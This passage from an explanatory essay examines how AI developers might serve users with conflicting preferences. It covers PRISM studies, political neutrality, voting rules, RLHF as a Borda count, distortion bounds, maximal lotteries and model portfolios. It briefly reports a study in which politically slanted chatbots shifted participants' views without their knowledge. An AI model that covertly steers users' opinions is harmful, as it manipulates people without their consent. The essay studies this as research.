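| Protestants and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable on household income | 0.039 |
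| Women and men | 0.010 |

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria equals a little under half a step on a five-point scale, on every question. Reweighting the samples to give each country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in how well individuals matched a model, about as much as 15 social and demographic characteristics combined. But when the researchers used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a person who seeks adventure, country explained much less for most models. So how well a model seems to represent a nation depends heavily on the survey questions.

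A developer can't tell from any of this which model Bulgarians would choose. The five-country study by Zhang and colleagues suggested that differences in survey answers may hardly affect what people want from everyday help. Someone in Stockholm who agrees with a model about nearly everything may still find it preachy. Even on political questions, a person may prefer a model with opposing views because she wants to test her own.

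The two measures could still be related. If people like to hear their own opinions, those whose views are closer to a model's should rate its political answers higher. Researchers could check this by giving the same people the survey and a set of answers to rate. Agreement with the model might correlate strongly with ratings of answers about same-sex marriage but hardly at all with ratings of answers about holiday plans. In that case, a mismatch in opinion would matter only to people who discuss politics with a chatbot.

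Opinion match may also be worth measuring for reasons unrelated to preference. Wightman and colleagues worry that widely used models could reinforce the values of people who are already privileged. That could happen even if poorer users were happy with the models, since people can enjoy using an assistant without noticing its views.

### Neutrality as a shared target

A neutral model has an obvious appeal when users disagree about politics, because nobody has to use an assistant that argues for the other side. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes that US President Trump has signed an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

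Neutrality may also protect people from influence they can't see. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers had Democrats and Republicans discuss US political topics with a model and then make decisions about them. The Hoover Institution describes an experiment of this kind in which slanted models changed participants' minds on certain issues. Nobody had told the participants the model might be biased, and those who knew more about language models seemed less likely to change their minds. So, as with flattery, a user's choice of a slanted model is poor evidence that it serves her well.

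The main objection is that people disagree about what counts as neutral. They disagree about which questions are open. One user may regard the safety of a vaccine as settled while another thinks it is still in dispute, and a both-sides answer would mislead the public if the evidence is clear. They also disagree about wording, since "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" each sound biased to some people. The relevant sides also vary by country. An answer that balances the two main American positions on health care may leave out a view that is mainstream in Denmark.

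A middle position isn't neutral either. If a model recommends a small rise in the minimum wage, its answer conflicts with the views of people who want a large rise and people who want none. The midpoint answers that scored highly in the Ghent study have the same problem, because "neither agree nor disagree" is itself an opinion when most people have a firm view.

Developers can still make some models seem more neutral to both parties, despite this strong objection. Suppose political positions lie on a line, with negative numbers to the left, and that on average Democrats see −1 as neutral and Republicans see +1 as neutral. No model can seem neutral to both, but moving a model from −3 to −1 makes it seem less left-leaning to both. Moving it further toward +1 makes it more acceptable to Republicans but starts to make it look biased to Democrats. Since many Democrats also perceived the 2025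 models as left-leaning, those models were probably to the left of both parties' idea of neutral. A developer who wanted to reduce perceived slant could have moved them some way to the right before having to decide whose definition of neutral to use.

A developer can pursue neutrality by having the model decline every political question. This treats the parties equally, but if users dislike these refusals as much as Arena voters disliked ethical refusals in general, it will satisfy few of them. Presenting both sides gives users arguments to consider, and Gemini's results suggest that a model can do this consistently, even in 30 words. This approach will still frustrate users who have already read both sides and want help deciding how to vote.

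Participants in discussions described by the Hoover Institution largely agreed that a government order for all AI models to be neutral was unlikely to solve the problem, because the practical difficulties are nearly endless. The alternative is a range of assistants with different political views. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that this could become a healthy competition between informed perspectives or a media system that billionaires control. People who pick an openly conservative assistant would at least know what they were choosing if its description were accurate, but in the Post's test of Grok and Arya, the descriptions were mostly inaccurate.

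## Choosing one model for people who disagree

A developer with one default model can't give every user the version they like best. The developer's choice of model depends on whom it asks and how it combines their answers.

### Small panels and narrow panels

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to test how much who chooses the model matters. Each simulated panel picked the model it rated highest on average from the 21 existing ones, though ideally the researchers would have trained a new model on each panel's feedback. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample that roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

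The researchers then calculated how well each panel's choice served both the whole US sample and the people in it who were not men, not White, or under 45. They used two welfare measures, which are rules for turning many people's ratings into one number. The mean rating is the average score a group gave the model. The mean choice probability is how often the group's members rated the model highest when its answer was on their screen.

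Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. A panel of ten yields only about ten ratings per model, and Kirk and colleagues note that in very small samples almost any model could rank highly. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average of ten ratings is typically off by 9 points. With nearly a hundred ratings per model, from a panel of 100, the typical error falls to 3.

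All-male panels served the US sample worse than mixed panels of the same size. For any minimum level of welfare, an all-male panel's choice was at least as likely to fall below it as a mixed panel's choice. All-White panels seemed to serve the sample as a whole better than mixed panels did, but they served people who were not White worse. This can happen if White participants favour the overall winner by a wider margin than others do, because an all-White panel then picks it more reliably.

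This method ranks the panels but doesn't show how much anyone lost. It also favours mixed panels, because panel members' own ratings count towards the welfare of the groups they belong to. About half of a mixed panel are not men. If they happen to score a model generously, their ratings help it win and also raise its measured welfare among people who are not men. An all-male panel has no members in that group, so it gets no such help. Calculating welfare only from people outside the panel would remove this advantage. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate differences in people's tastes from differences in the topics they discussed.

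### A favourite with 45 per cent

When the most popular model in the US sample appeared with three others chosen at random, it had, on average, at most a 45 per cent chance of being preferred. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone's preferences.

That conclusion may be right, but the 45 per cent figure is weak evidence for it. Random choice would give 25 per cent, or slightly more, because some participants saw fewer than four answers. Suppose everyone agrees which model is best but judges a little erratically. If the best model beats each of three equal rivals with odds of $w$ to 1, people pick it from the four with probability

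$$\frac{w}{w+3}$$

This equals 45 per cent when $w$ is about 2.45. Such a model would win 71 per cent of its pairwise comparisons and have a large lead of 156 Elo points over its rivals. Kirk and colleagues point out that the chance of someone picking the winner over all 20 other models must be lower than 45 per cent. The same formula gives 11 per cent, even though everyone in this population has the same tastes.

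People are also inconsistent in their own choices. In PRISM-X, participants gave their highest rating and their first rank to the same model only 69 per cent of the time, so even a model that everyone favoured would get well under 100 per cent of the votes. The winner probably also lost some votes because topics differed. Americans therefore disagree less about how a model should behave than the 45 per cent suggests.

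PRISM has more direct evidence in 40 cases where two or more people happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores for an answer differed by 35 points on average, compared with about 6 points when one person rated identical answers. Some of these differences look like real disagreement, as when one model answered "Does God exist?" with a bare "yes" and three people gave it 71, 17 and 17. But three people also gave 24, 100 and 1 to the same polite greeting, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how people use the slider. The comparison is also uneven, because a person who rated identical answers usually saw them side by side, which makes it easy to be consistent.

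### One set of rankings, three winners

Even if we ask every user, we still have to decide how to combine their preferences. Suppose 100 people compare the three answers to the user who wants to quit her job. Model $A$ gives the warm answer, $B$ gives the list of considerations, and $C$ gives the blunt advice to stay.

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
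| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

$A$ has the most first choices, but 60 people prefer $B$ to $A$ and 65 prefer $B$ to $C$, so $B$ beats both head to head. $B$ also wins the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, with 125 points to 95 for $C$ and 80 for $A$. A runoff removes the model with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. This eliminates $B$, and $C$ then beats $A$ by 60 to 40.

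PRISM's mean choice probability counts only how often each answer on the screen is ranked first, so with all three answers shown it would pick $A$. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard with equal numbers of votes on each pair would put $B$ first. Which is better depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which the rankings don't show. $B$ is a good compromise if the 40 people who want warmth would be almost as happy with the list, but if they would find it useless, $B$ may be a model that nobody much likes.

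Sometimes no model beats every other. Change the rankings as follows:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

Now $A$ beats $B$ by 65 to 35, $B$ beats $C$ by 75 to 25, and $C$ beats $A$ by 60 to 40. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, discuss a rule called Ranked Pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in such a cycle. Ignoring $C$'s win over $A$ leaves the order $A$, $B$, $C$. The Borda count instead ranks $B$ first with 110 points, followed by $A$ with 105 and $C$ with 85.

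Conitzer and colleagues trace the modern study of such problems to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of the 1950s. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking. He proved that with three or more options, no such rule can meet three conditions at once: it ranks $A$ above $B$ whenever everyone does, it does not simply copy one person's ranking, and its order for $A$ and $B$ depends only on how people rank those two.

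The Borda count breaks the last condition. Without $C$, model $A$ would beat $B$ by 65 to 35, so $B$ wins only because of a model that comes last. Entering a copy of a model can also change the result. If $B$'s developer enters a copy of $B$, and users split evenly between the two, $A$'s average win rate rises from 52.5 to 56.7 per cent because it now beats two opponents easily. $B$'s average falls from 55 to 53.3 per cent, and it loses first place to $A$. This is a practical problem on leaderboards where developers enter many versions of the same model.

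### The average and the worst-off group

Ratings include some information about how strongly people feel, but they raise another question. Suppose one model gets a rating of 80 from a group that makes up 80 per cent of users and 30 from the remaining 20 per cent. Another model gets 65 from everyone. The averages are

$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 30 = 70 \quad \text{and} \quad 65$$

A developer who maximises the average picks the first model. A developer who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible picks the second, because its worst-off group gets 65 rather than 30. This second approach is the max-min rule, which gives *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues, its name. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, summarise that paper as arguing that standard training may follow a majority and ignore a minority.

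Max-min is appealing when a minority needs something from a model that others can easily do without. But it can also make the majority much worse off for a small gain to the minority. If a third model got 32 from the large group and 31 from the small one, it would rank above the first model under max-min. The small group would gain one point, the large group would lose 48, and the average would drop from 70 to about 32.

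Max-min also depends on how one defines the groups and whether they use the rating scale in the same way. A group of strict raters would give low ratings even if its members were content, so the rule would keep choosing models to please them. With many small groups, sampling error will often determine which group has the lowest average.

### What preference training computes

Training a model on pairwise comparisons applies a voting rule, though developers rarely choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ, the usual method ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives.

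The reason is fairly simple. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a Bradley-Terry score $r$ to each answer and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a, b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. The left side grows with $r_a$, so an answer with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. This result assumes unlimited votes, with every pair equally common, and scores that can take any value. The proof also adds a small term that keeps the scores finite. Real training has limited data and uses a neural network that must generalise from one answer to another, so the scores follow average win rates only approximately.

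Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users rate an answer 75 without the grant and 70 with it, while the other 20 per cent rate it 40 without the grant and 95 with it. Including the grant gives a higher average rating, 75 against 68. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

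The Borda count produces the same order as average utility in some cases. One sufficient condition is that personal differences act like random noise that is independent and equally large for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition, because income changes the value of one answer far more than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if each person always picks the answer she prefers, no method can recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone in every case. They don't treat average utility as ideal, because it gives full weight to strong feelings, including the extreme and dangerous wishes of a small group, whose influence the Borda count reduces.

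Another weakness is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the cycle above, $B$ led $A$ by 110 Borda points to 105. If ten of $A$'s 40 supporters falsely ranked $B$ last, $B$ would drop to 100 and $A$ would win. A paid rater with a few dozen votes has little reason to do this, but an organised campaign might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy: predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling the votes by type. The answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness votes and 77 per cent for the harmlessness votes, but only 53 per cent for the two together, so the program had detected the conflict. The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, which resembles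 max-min. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the best version scored the harmful answer higher 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for standard scoring. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by 2 percentage points.

Training can also break more basic rules. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case where each voter's taste is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as an answer's length and warmth, and the trained scores must take the same form. They consider two rules. The first is that if every voter ranks one answer above another, the trained scores should too. The second is that if scores of this form can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the trained scores should produce that ranking.

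*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that even optimally trained scores of this form can violate both requirements. A model could therefore learn to rank an answer above one that every rater preferred. This can't happen under the ordinary Borda count, because an answer that everyone prefers always gets more points. The problem comes from restricting scores to this form, since the weights that best fit all the votes may not resemble any voter's own weights. Ge and colleagues give a rule that meets both requirements, based on Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat head to head.

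### Choosing by lottery

When most users prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, most users will prefer another model to whichever one is chosen. A maximal lottery instead picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that no other model or mixture of models beats the lottery on average. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each secretly pick a model and a random user votes between them.

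In the cycle above, the lottery picks $A$ 50 per cent of the time, $C$ 30 per cent and $B$ 20 per cent. Against $A$, it picks $B$ 20 per cent of the time and loses by 30 percentage points, and picks $C$ 30 per cent of the time and wins by 20. The losses and wins cancel out, and the same happens against $B$ and $C$. In the earlier example, where $B$ beat both rivals, the lottery picks $B$ every time. The lottery also avoids the problem with copies, because two copies of $B$ would split $B$'s 20 per cent.

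Gölz and colleagues compare this rule with standard training by their distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method delivers, in the worst possible population. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that every user votes by her own Bradley-Terry formula. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably her votes follow her preferences. With unlimited voters who vote once each, and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

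$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this number. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for the Borda count is higher, but at most the square of this number.

| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
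| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion grows as people more reliably pick the answer they prefer, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. Someone who picks an answer 55 per cent of the time probably likes it only a little more than the alternative, but someone who always picks her favourite may care a lot or hardly at all.

The proof uses a population in which one vote per person gives no useful information about which answer is best. With $\beta = 5$, 20 per cent of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80 per cent value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority votes for the special answer almost every time and the majority votes against it only 62 per cent of the time, so it wins about half its votes. All the other pairs split evenly too. The special answer has an average value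 of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish them. Several votes from each person could reveal the special answer, but not under the Borda count or maximal lotteries, which ignore who cast which vote.

These are worst cases, and losses in real populations may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) tested a lottery method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one vote per person. The worst-served group got about 78 per cent of what its own best fixed lottery would have given it, a distortion of 1.28. A method that could give different groups different lotteries reduced the distortion to 1.08. This shows that losses on human ratings can be modest, although choosing coffee is very different from choosing medical advice.

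Standard training does worse in theory when the new model must stay close to its base model, as it must in practice. Distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare answers $a$ and $b$ with a popular third answer that the base model almost never gives. Most users slightly prefer $a$ to $b$, but a tiny minority loves $b$, which therefore wins slightly more often against the popular answer. The model can't learn to give the popular answer often, so it ends up giving $b$ rather than $a$. The example requires a large mismatch between the answers raters see and the answers the base model produces. Whether the same thing can happen without one is an open question. DPO, the method used in PRISM-X, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

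### Lotteries on Arena and HUMAINE votes

A maximal lottery based on pooled votes can change abruptly when the mix of voters changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English speakers prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $A$ to $C$, each by 80 to 20. Spanish speakers agree on the first two pairs but prefer $C$ to $A$ by 80 to 20. The lottery gives $A$ all of the probability if 51 per cent of users speak English, but if 49 per cent do, it gives $A$ and $C$ about half each and $B$ 1 per cent.

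Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which apply max-min to the mix of voters. A robust lottery $p$ maximises

$$\min_{w} \min_{q} \; p^\top M(w)\, q$$

where $q$ is the opposing model or mixture, and $M(w)$ holds the margins of victory when the groups have weights $w$. A setting called the radius limits how far the weights may move from those in the data. With a radius of 0 this is the ordinary maximal lottery, and with a radius of 1 it protects every group, however small.

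The researchers tried this on 37,109 Arena votes from 2025, covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery did better for the groups with the lowest win rates and slightly worse for those with the highest. The same happened with 15 models from HUMAINE when people were grouped by ethnicity.

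This is evidence that spreading the probability over several models makes the result more stable, and weaker evidence that speakers of different languages want different models. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so the 2,565 Chinese votes average about ten per pair, and about two per pair in the test data. With so few votes, a single model's record against each opponent is very noisy, and averaging over four strong models reduces the noise. The worst result could therefore improve even if all four language groups had identical tastes. The HUMAINE results support this explanation, because the robust lottery also helped there even though rankings by ethnicity differed by little more than chance would produce.

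Khalaf and colleagues report direct signs of disagreement. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, they put the chance that two randomly drawn groups have opposite preferences at 47 per cent. But this measure ignores the size of each majority. English speakers, who cast 54 of the 86 votes on this pair, preferred Opus, while speakers of Polish (17 votes), Russian (10) and Chinese (5) preferred Gemini. Those totals alone give the 47 per cent, since $2 \times \frac{54}{86} \times \frac{32}{86} = 0.47$. The pairs reported are the five most extreme of 253. If everyone had voted by tossing a coin, the three smaller groups would all have opposed the English speakers on about one pair in eight, or about 32 pairs.

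### What a random choice would mean for users

A developer could run a lottery in several ways. One draw for everybody would be fair beforehand, but everyone would then have the same model and some people would dislike it. A new draw for every conversation would give each user some of what she wants, but would make the assistant unpredictable. The woman who wants to quit might get sympathy on Monday and a lecture on Tuesday, and reasonably wonder which to believe. One permanent draw per user would keep the assistant consistent, but one person would have the warm model and her sister the blunt one for no reason either could discover.

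Chat models already answer partly at random, and a little more variety in tone might do no harm. Choosing at random whether a model warns someone about a dangerous dose would be much harder to defend, even if voters were evenly divided.

Khalaf and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million input tokens and Llama 4 Maverick at $0.24, so two users paying the same subscription could receive very different value. Their method can cap the average cost, and the robust lottery still protected the worst-off group better than the ordinary lottery at each budget they tried.

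A lottery also ignores what a developer knows about each user. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of the users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second. Every fixed lottery gives an average value of 0.5, while giving each user their favourite answer gives 1. The more sharply people disagree, the stronger the case for offering a portfolio of models, or at least a choice. Someone who only wants to know which models are good can use the lottery as a shortlist without assigning anyone a model at random, since the models with nonzero probability form a top tier.

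### Whether preferences should decide at all

All of these rules are attempts to find the best way to combine people's existing preferences. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that the task is instead to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an assistant should meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people concerned would negotiate.

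This is somewhat plausible for the user who wants to quit. We would expect a careers adviser to ask about her savings even if she disliked the question, and we wouldn't judge the profession by how clients rated it straight after a meeting.

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to collect preferences, but they take the challenge seriously. They note that people who are short-sighted or lack information may want things that are bad for them, and flattery is a likely example. People's preferences can also conflict with other people's interests. And researchers who combine ratings without considering who gave them and why may quietly reinforce the biases of those who already have power.

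However, people will still disagree about what the standards should require. Even those who agree that an adviser should mention the risks may disagree about how bluntly to do so. Whoever negotiates the standards will need a way to settle such differences, just as Anthropic needed a formula to decide which of the public's proposed rules to include. If nobody asks the users, the standards are likely to reflect the developer's own preferences.

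Supporters of participation reply that people should have a say in systems that affect them, even where their preferences shouldn't settle the matter. People know things about their own communities that a developer doesn't, and Kirk and colleagues describe taking part as a matter of justice. But they acknowledge that this kind of participation is still limited. They paid people £9 an hour to rate answers, and raters like these don't usually share in the profits from the models they improve. The participants also didn't talk to each other. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that group discussion may lead to different results, and it probably would for some requests. For example, someone who wants help reading an ex-partner's messages might reconsider after hearing from a person whose own messages had been read.

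Preferences therefore deserve more weight on length and tone than on drug doses or requests that affect someone else. Even where preferences should count, naming only the winner hides how people divided, and Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements before combining the ratings. In the first example above, the developer would report that 40 users liked the warm answer best and 60 liked it least before reporting that the list had won.

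## Several models, personal models and adjustable defaults

If a developer learns that 40 users like the warm answer best and 60 like it least, the developer can offer several models, adapt one model to each user, or let users change the defaults. All of these depend on working out what suits a particular person, which is harder than showing that people differ.

### How a portfolio covers votes

Moondra and colleagues proposed a way to choose a portfolio, a small set of rankings or models in which at least one suits nearly everybody. They started with their 389 rankings of 52 Arena models, one fitted to all the votes and the rest to groups of votes. A ranking covers a vote if, under that ranking, the losing model's chance of winning was at most $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.35, the winner's chance must have been at least 65 per cent, which requires a lead of about 108 Elo points.

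A program then builds the portfolio one ranking at a time, always adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered, until it reaches a target such as 95 per cent of the votes. Suppose ranking P covers votes 1 to 5, Q covers 3 to 6, and R covers 6 to 8. The program picks P and then R, even though Q covers more votes than R, because R adds three new votes and Q would add only one.

Five rankings chosen this way covered over 96 per cent of the Arena votes, while the pooled ranking covered 21 per cent, apparently with $\lambda$ set to 0.35. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users belong to one of five "preference clusters".

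This doesn't follow, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, and the program picks the ranking using the result of the vote. Suppose everyone has the same mild preference and picks $A$ over $B$ 60 per cent of the time. An accurate ranking gives $A$ a 60 per cent chance and covers none of the votes, because the threshold is 65 per cent. A ranking that gives $A$ a 99 per cent chance covers 60 per cent of the votes, and adding one that gives $B$ a 99 per cent chance covers the rest, so two contradictory, overconfident rankings cover every vote even though everyone has the same preference.

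Even random rankings do well on this measure. If a ranking lists the models in random order with very large gaps between them, it covers about half of all votes. Five such rankings all miss a given vote with probability $1/2^5$, or 1 in 32, so together they cover about 97 per cent. The five rankings the program chose were not random, but some may come from groups with little more than the minimum of 50 votes, where scores tend to be extreme for the reasons given earlier. The five rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. None came from English prompts, so every English vote they cover is covered by a ranking from another language.

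Moondra and colleagues also chose portfolios of models. A vote compares only two models, so they had to estimate what the voter would have thought of the other 50. They averaged the predictions of all 389 rankings, giving more weight to those that had predicted the vote well. A model covers a vote if its estimated chance of being at least as good as the actual winner is 80 per cent or more.

| Six models chosen by | Share of votes covered |
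|---|---|
| Adding the best ranking at each step | 61% |
| Integer programming, which picks the whole set of rankings at once | 39% |
| Taking the top six of the pooled ranking | 21% |

The second row matches the abstract's claim that six chosen models cover twice as many votes as the top six, but the rows may not be comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in two of the three lists, and alone it covers 16.2 per cent of votes in one and 10.6 per cent in the other. A model should cover the same votes at the same threshold, so the calculation seems to differ between lists.

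The comparison does show why the six top-ranked models are a poor set to offer users. Three of the top five were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the second raised coverage by less than one percentage point. Someone who dislikes one version will probably dislike the others, so a developer offering six models should choose ones that behave differently.

### Matching people to models

A user needs to know which model to use before she has judged the answers. The same difficulty arises in the paper's other example, a portfolio of models that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Four models covered 90 per cent of defendants, meaning that for each of these defendants at least one of the four predictions was within 0.45 of the truth. This is little help to a court, which doesn't know which of the four to rely on until it is clear whether the defendant has reoffended.

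How good must the matching be? Suppose 60 per cent of users want a warm model and 40 per cent want a blunt one, and everyone rates the right model 80 and the wrong one 40. Giving everybody the warm model produces an average of 64. If the developer offers both and matches a share $m$ of each group correctly, the average is

$$80m + 40(1-m) = 40 + 40m$$

This exceeds 64 only when $m$ is above 0.6. A developer who guesses right half the time gets an average of 60 and would do better with one model. Matching three-quarters of users correctly gives an average of 70, still well below the 80 from perfect matching.

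Demographic information is unlikely to be enough to choose a model for each person. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the descriptions of good AI behaviour that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote in 2023. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for qualities such as friendliness, kindness and support. Since 23 per cent of all participants asked for these qualities, probably around 17 per cent of men and 29 per cent of women did. A developer who gave women a warm model and men a cool one would be guessing what most of them wanted, because most women and most men did not ask for warmth.

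People's past judgements seem to be more informative than their demographics. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred short written descriptions of raters' values from their past judgements. These descriptions preserved more than 70 per cent of the predictive information in the judgements, and groups of raters based on them were far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size.

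PRISM-X supports the same conclusion. Participants gave the prompted model an average rating of 52 when the prompt described only their demographics, and 59 when it also included a summary of their past conversations and ratings. The individual model averaged 65, but it also had extra training and gave longer answers, so the comparison between the two prompts is better evidence about what information helps.

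### Three ways for one model to serve many people

A single model can also accommodate different preferences. Sorensen's dissertation defines a pluralistic model in three ways, which lead to quite different answers to the user who is sick of her job.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. The model would tell her that some people in her position should leave at once, that others should first find a new job, and what the choice depends on. The reply includes every reasonable view, but it is long and may frustrate someone who wanted a recommendation.

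A steerably pluralistic model has a default way of answering but adapts on request. If a user asks for a blunt answer, for example, the model gives one. This suits people who know what they want and think to ask for it.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 per cent of people would advise her to stay, the model advises staying in 70 per cent of conversations. This helps researchers simulate surveys, but an individual user gets one answer drawn at random, which has the same drawbacks as the lotteries discussed earlier.

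Sorensen found that the usual methods of teaching a model to follow instructions make it less pluralistic. The model gets worse at adopting other people's subjective judgements and at matching a population's spread of answers, and it keeps giving the same few answers to questions that have many good ones. Models without this training do better in these respects but follow instructions poorly. Sorensen's alternative, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on more than 40 datasets in which it must infer from examples what kind of answers to produce. It improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism, so the two goals don't have to conflict. But an ordinary chat model may have lost some of the range that a developer's tone setting is supposed to offer.

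### Defaults and requests

PRISM participants often wanted a model's behaviour to depend on the situation. They wrote that a model shouldn't do something by default but could if the user asked, or that it should behave differently with children. One wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A vote between two answers can't record these conditions. The participant would vote against a human-sounding answer, and training on that vote would teach the model to sound less human even with users who had asked it to sound human.

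Some preferences that seem to conflict are therefore compatible. A user who wants an impersonal assistant unless she asks for something else can share a model with a user who does ask. They only need to agree on how the model should behave when a user hasn't said what she wants.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted how many of the 1,500 participants asked for particular kinds of behaviour and how many rejected them.

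| Behaviour | Asked for it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to the context or the user | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Acting like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety restrictions | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Taking sides or influencing users | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Twelve per cent asked for some kind of customisation and 1 per cent rejected it. The 12 per cent includes participants who wanted the model to learn about them personally and others who only wanted it to be more formal at work than when telling a story, an example given in the survey question.

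The counts are rough, because two people coding the same responses agreed only moderately and the average response was 40 words long. Participants may have cared about things they didn't mention. Those who mentioned human-like behaviour were clearly divided on it, but 85 per cent of participants didn't mention it, and we can't tell whether they would have a preference.

The wish for adaptation may be growing. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used a language model to extract individual wishes from the same kind of description and grouped them by theme. The share of returning participants who wanted personalised guidance rose from 42.2 to 49.8 per cent in two years, and no other theme grew significantly. These shares are much higher than 12 per cent partly because the method and categories differed, so the rise is more informative than the level.

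### Public input on one written default

OpenAI has asked the public about its models' default behaviour more directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is debatable. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written principles.

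People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50 per cent, so 80 per cent is a good result. But GPT-5 Thinking might have agreed with people nearly as often without seeing the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on data related to human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the text. OpenAI could have tested this by also having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec.

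An average of 80 per cent is also little evidence of whether people agreed with each other. The study looked for preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left their disagreements to later research, noting that in some cases "no single default will satisfy everyone". OpenAI suggested that future work could define several defaults based on different perspectives and value systems. These would form a kind of portfolio, with the same problem of deciding which default each person gets.

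### Settings and memory

Commercial assistants already adapt to their users in two main ways. In the first, users write custom instructions or choose a personality. OpenAI offers custom personalities in ChatGPT, and Engadget has reported that users can adjust how warm and enthusiastic its answers are. In the second, usually called memory, the product collects information about the user and adds it to the system prompt. Kirk and colleagues describe this as retrieving and summarising earlier conversations.

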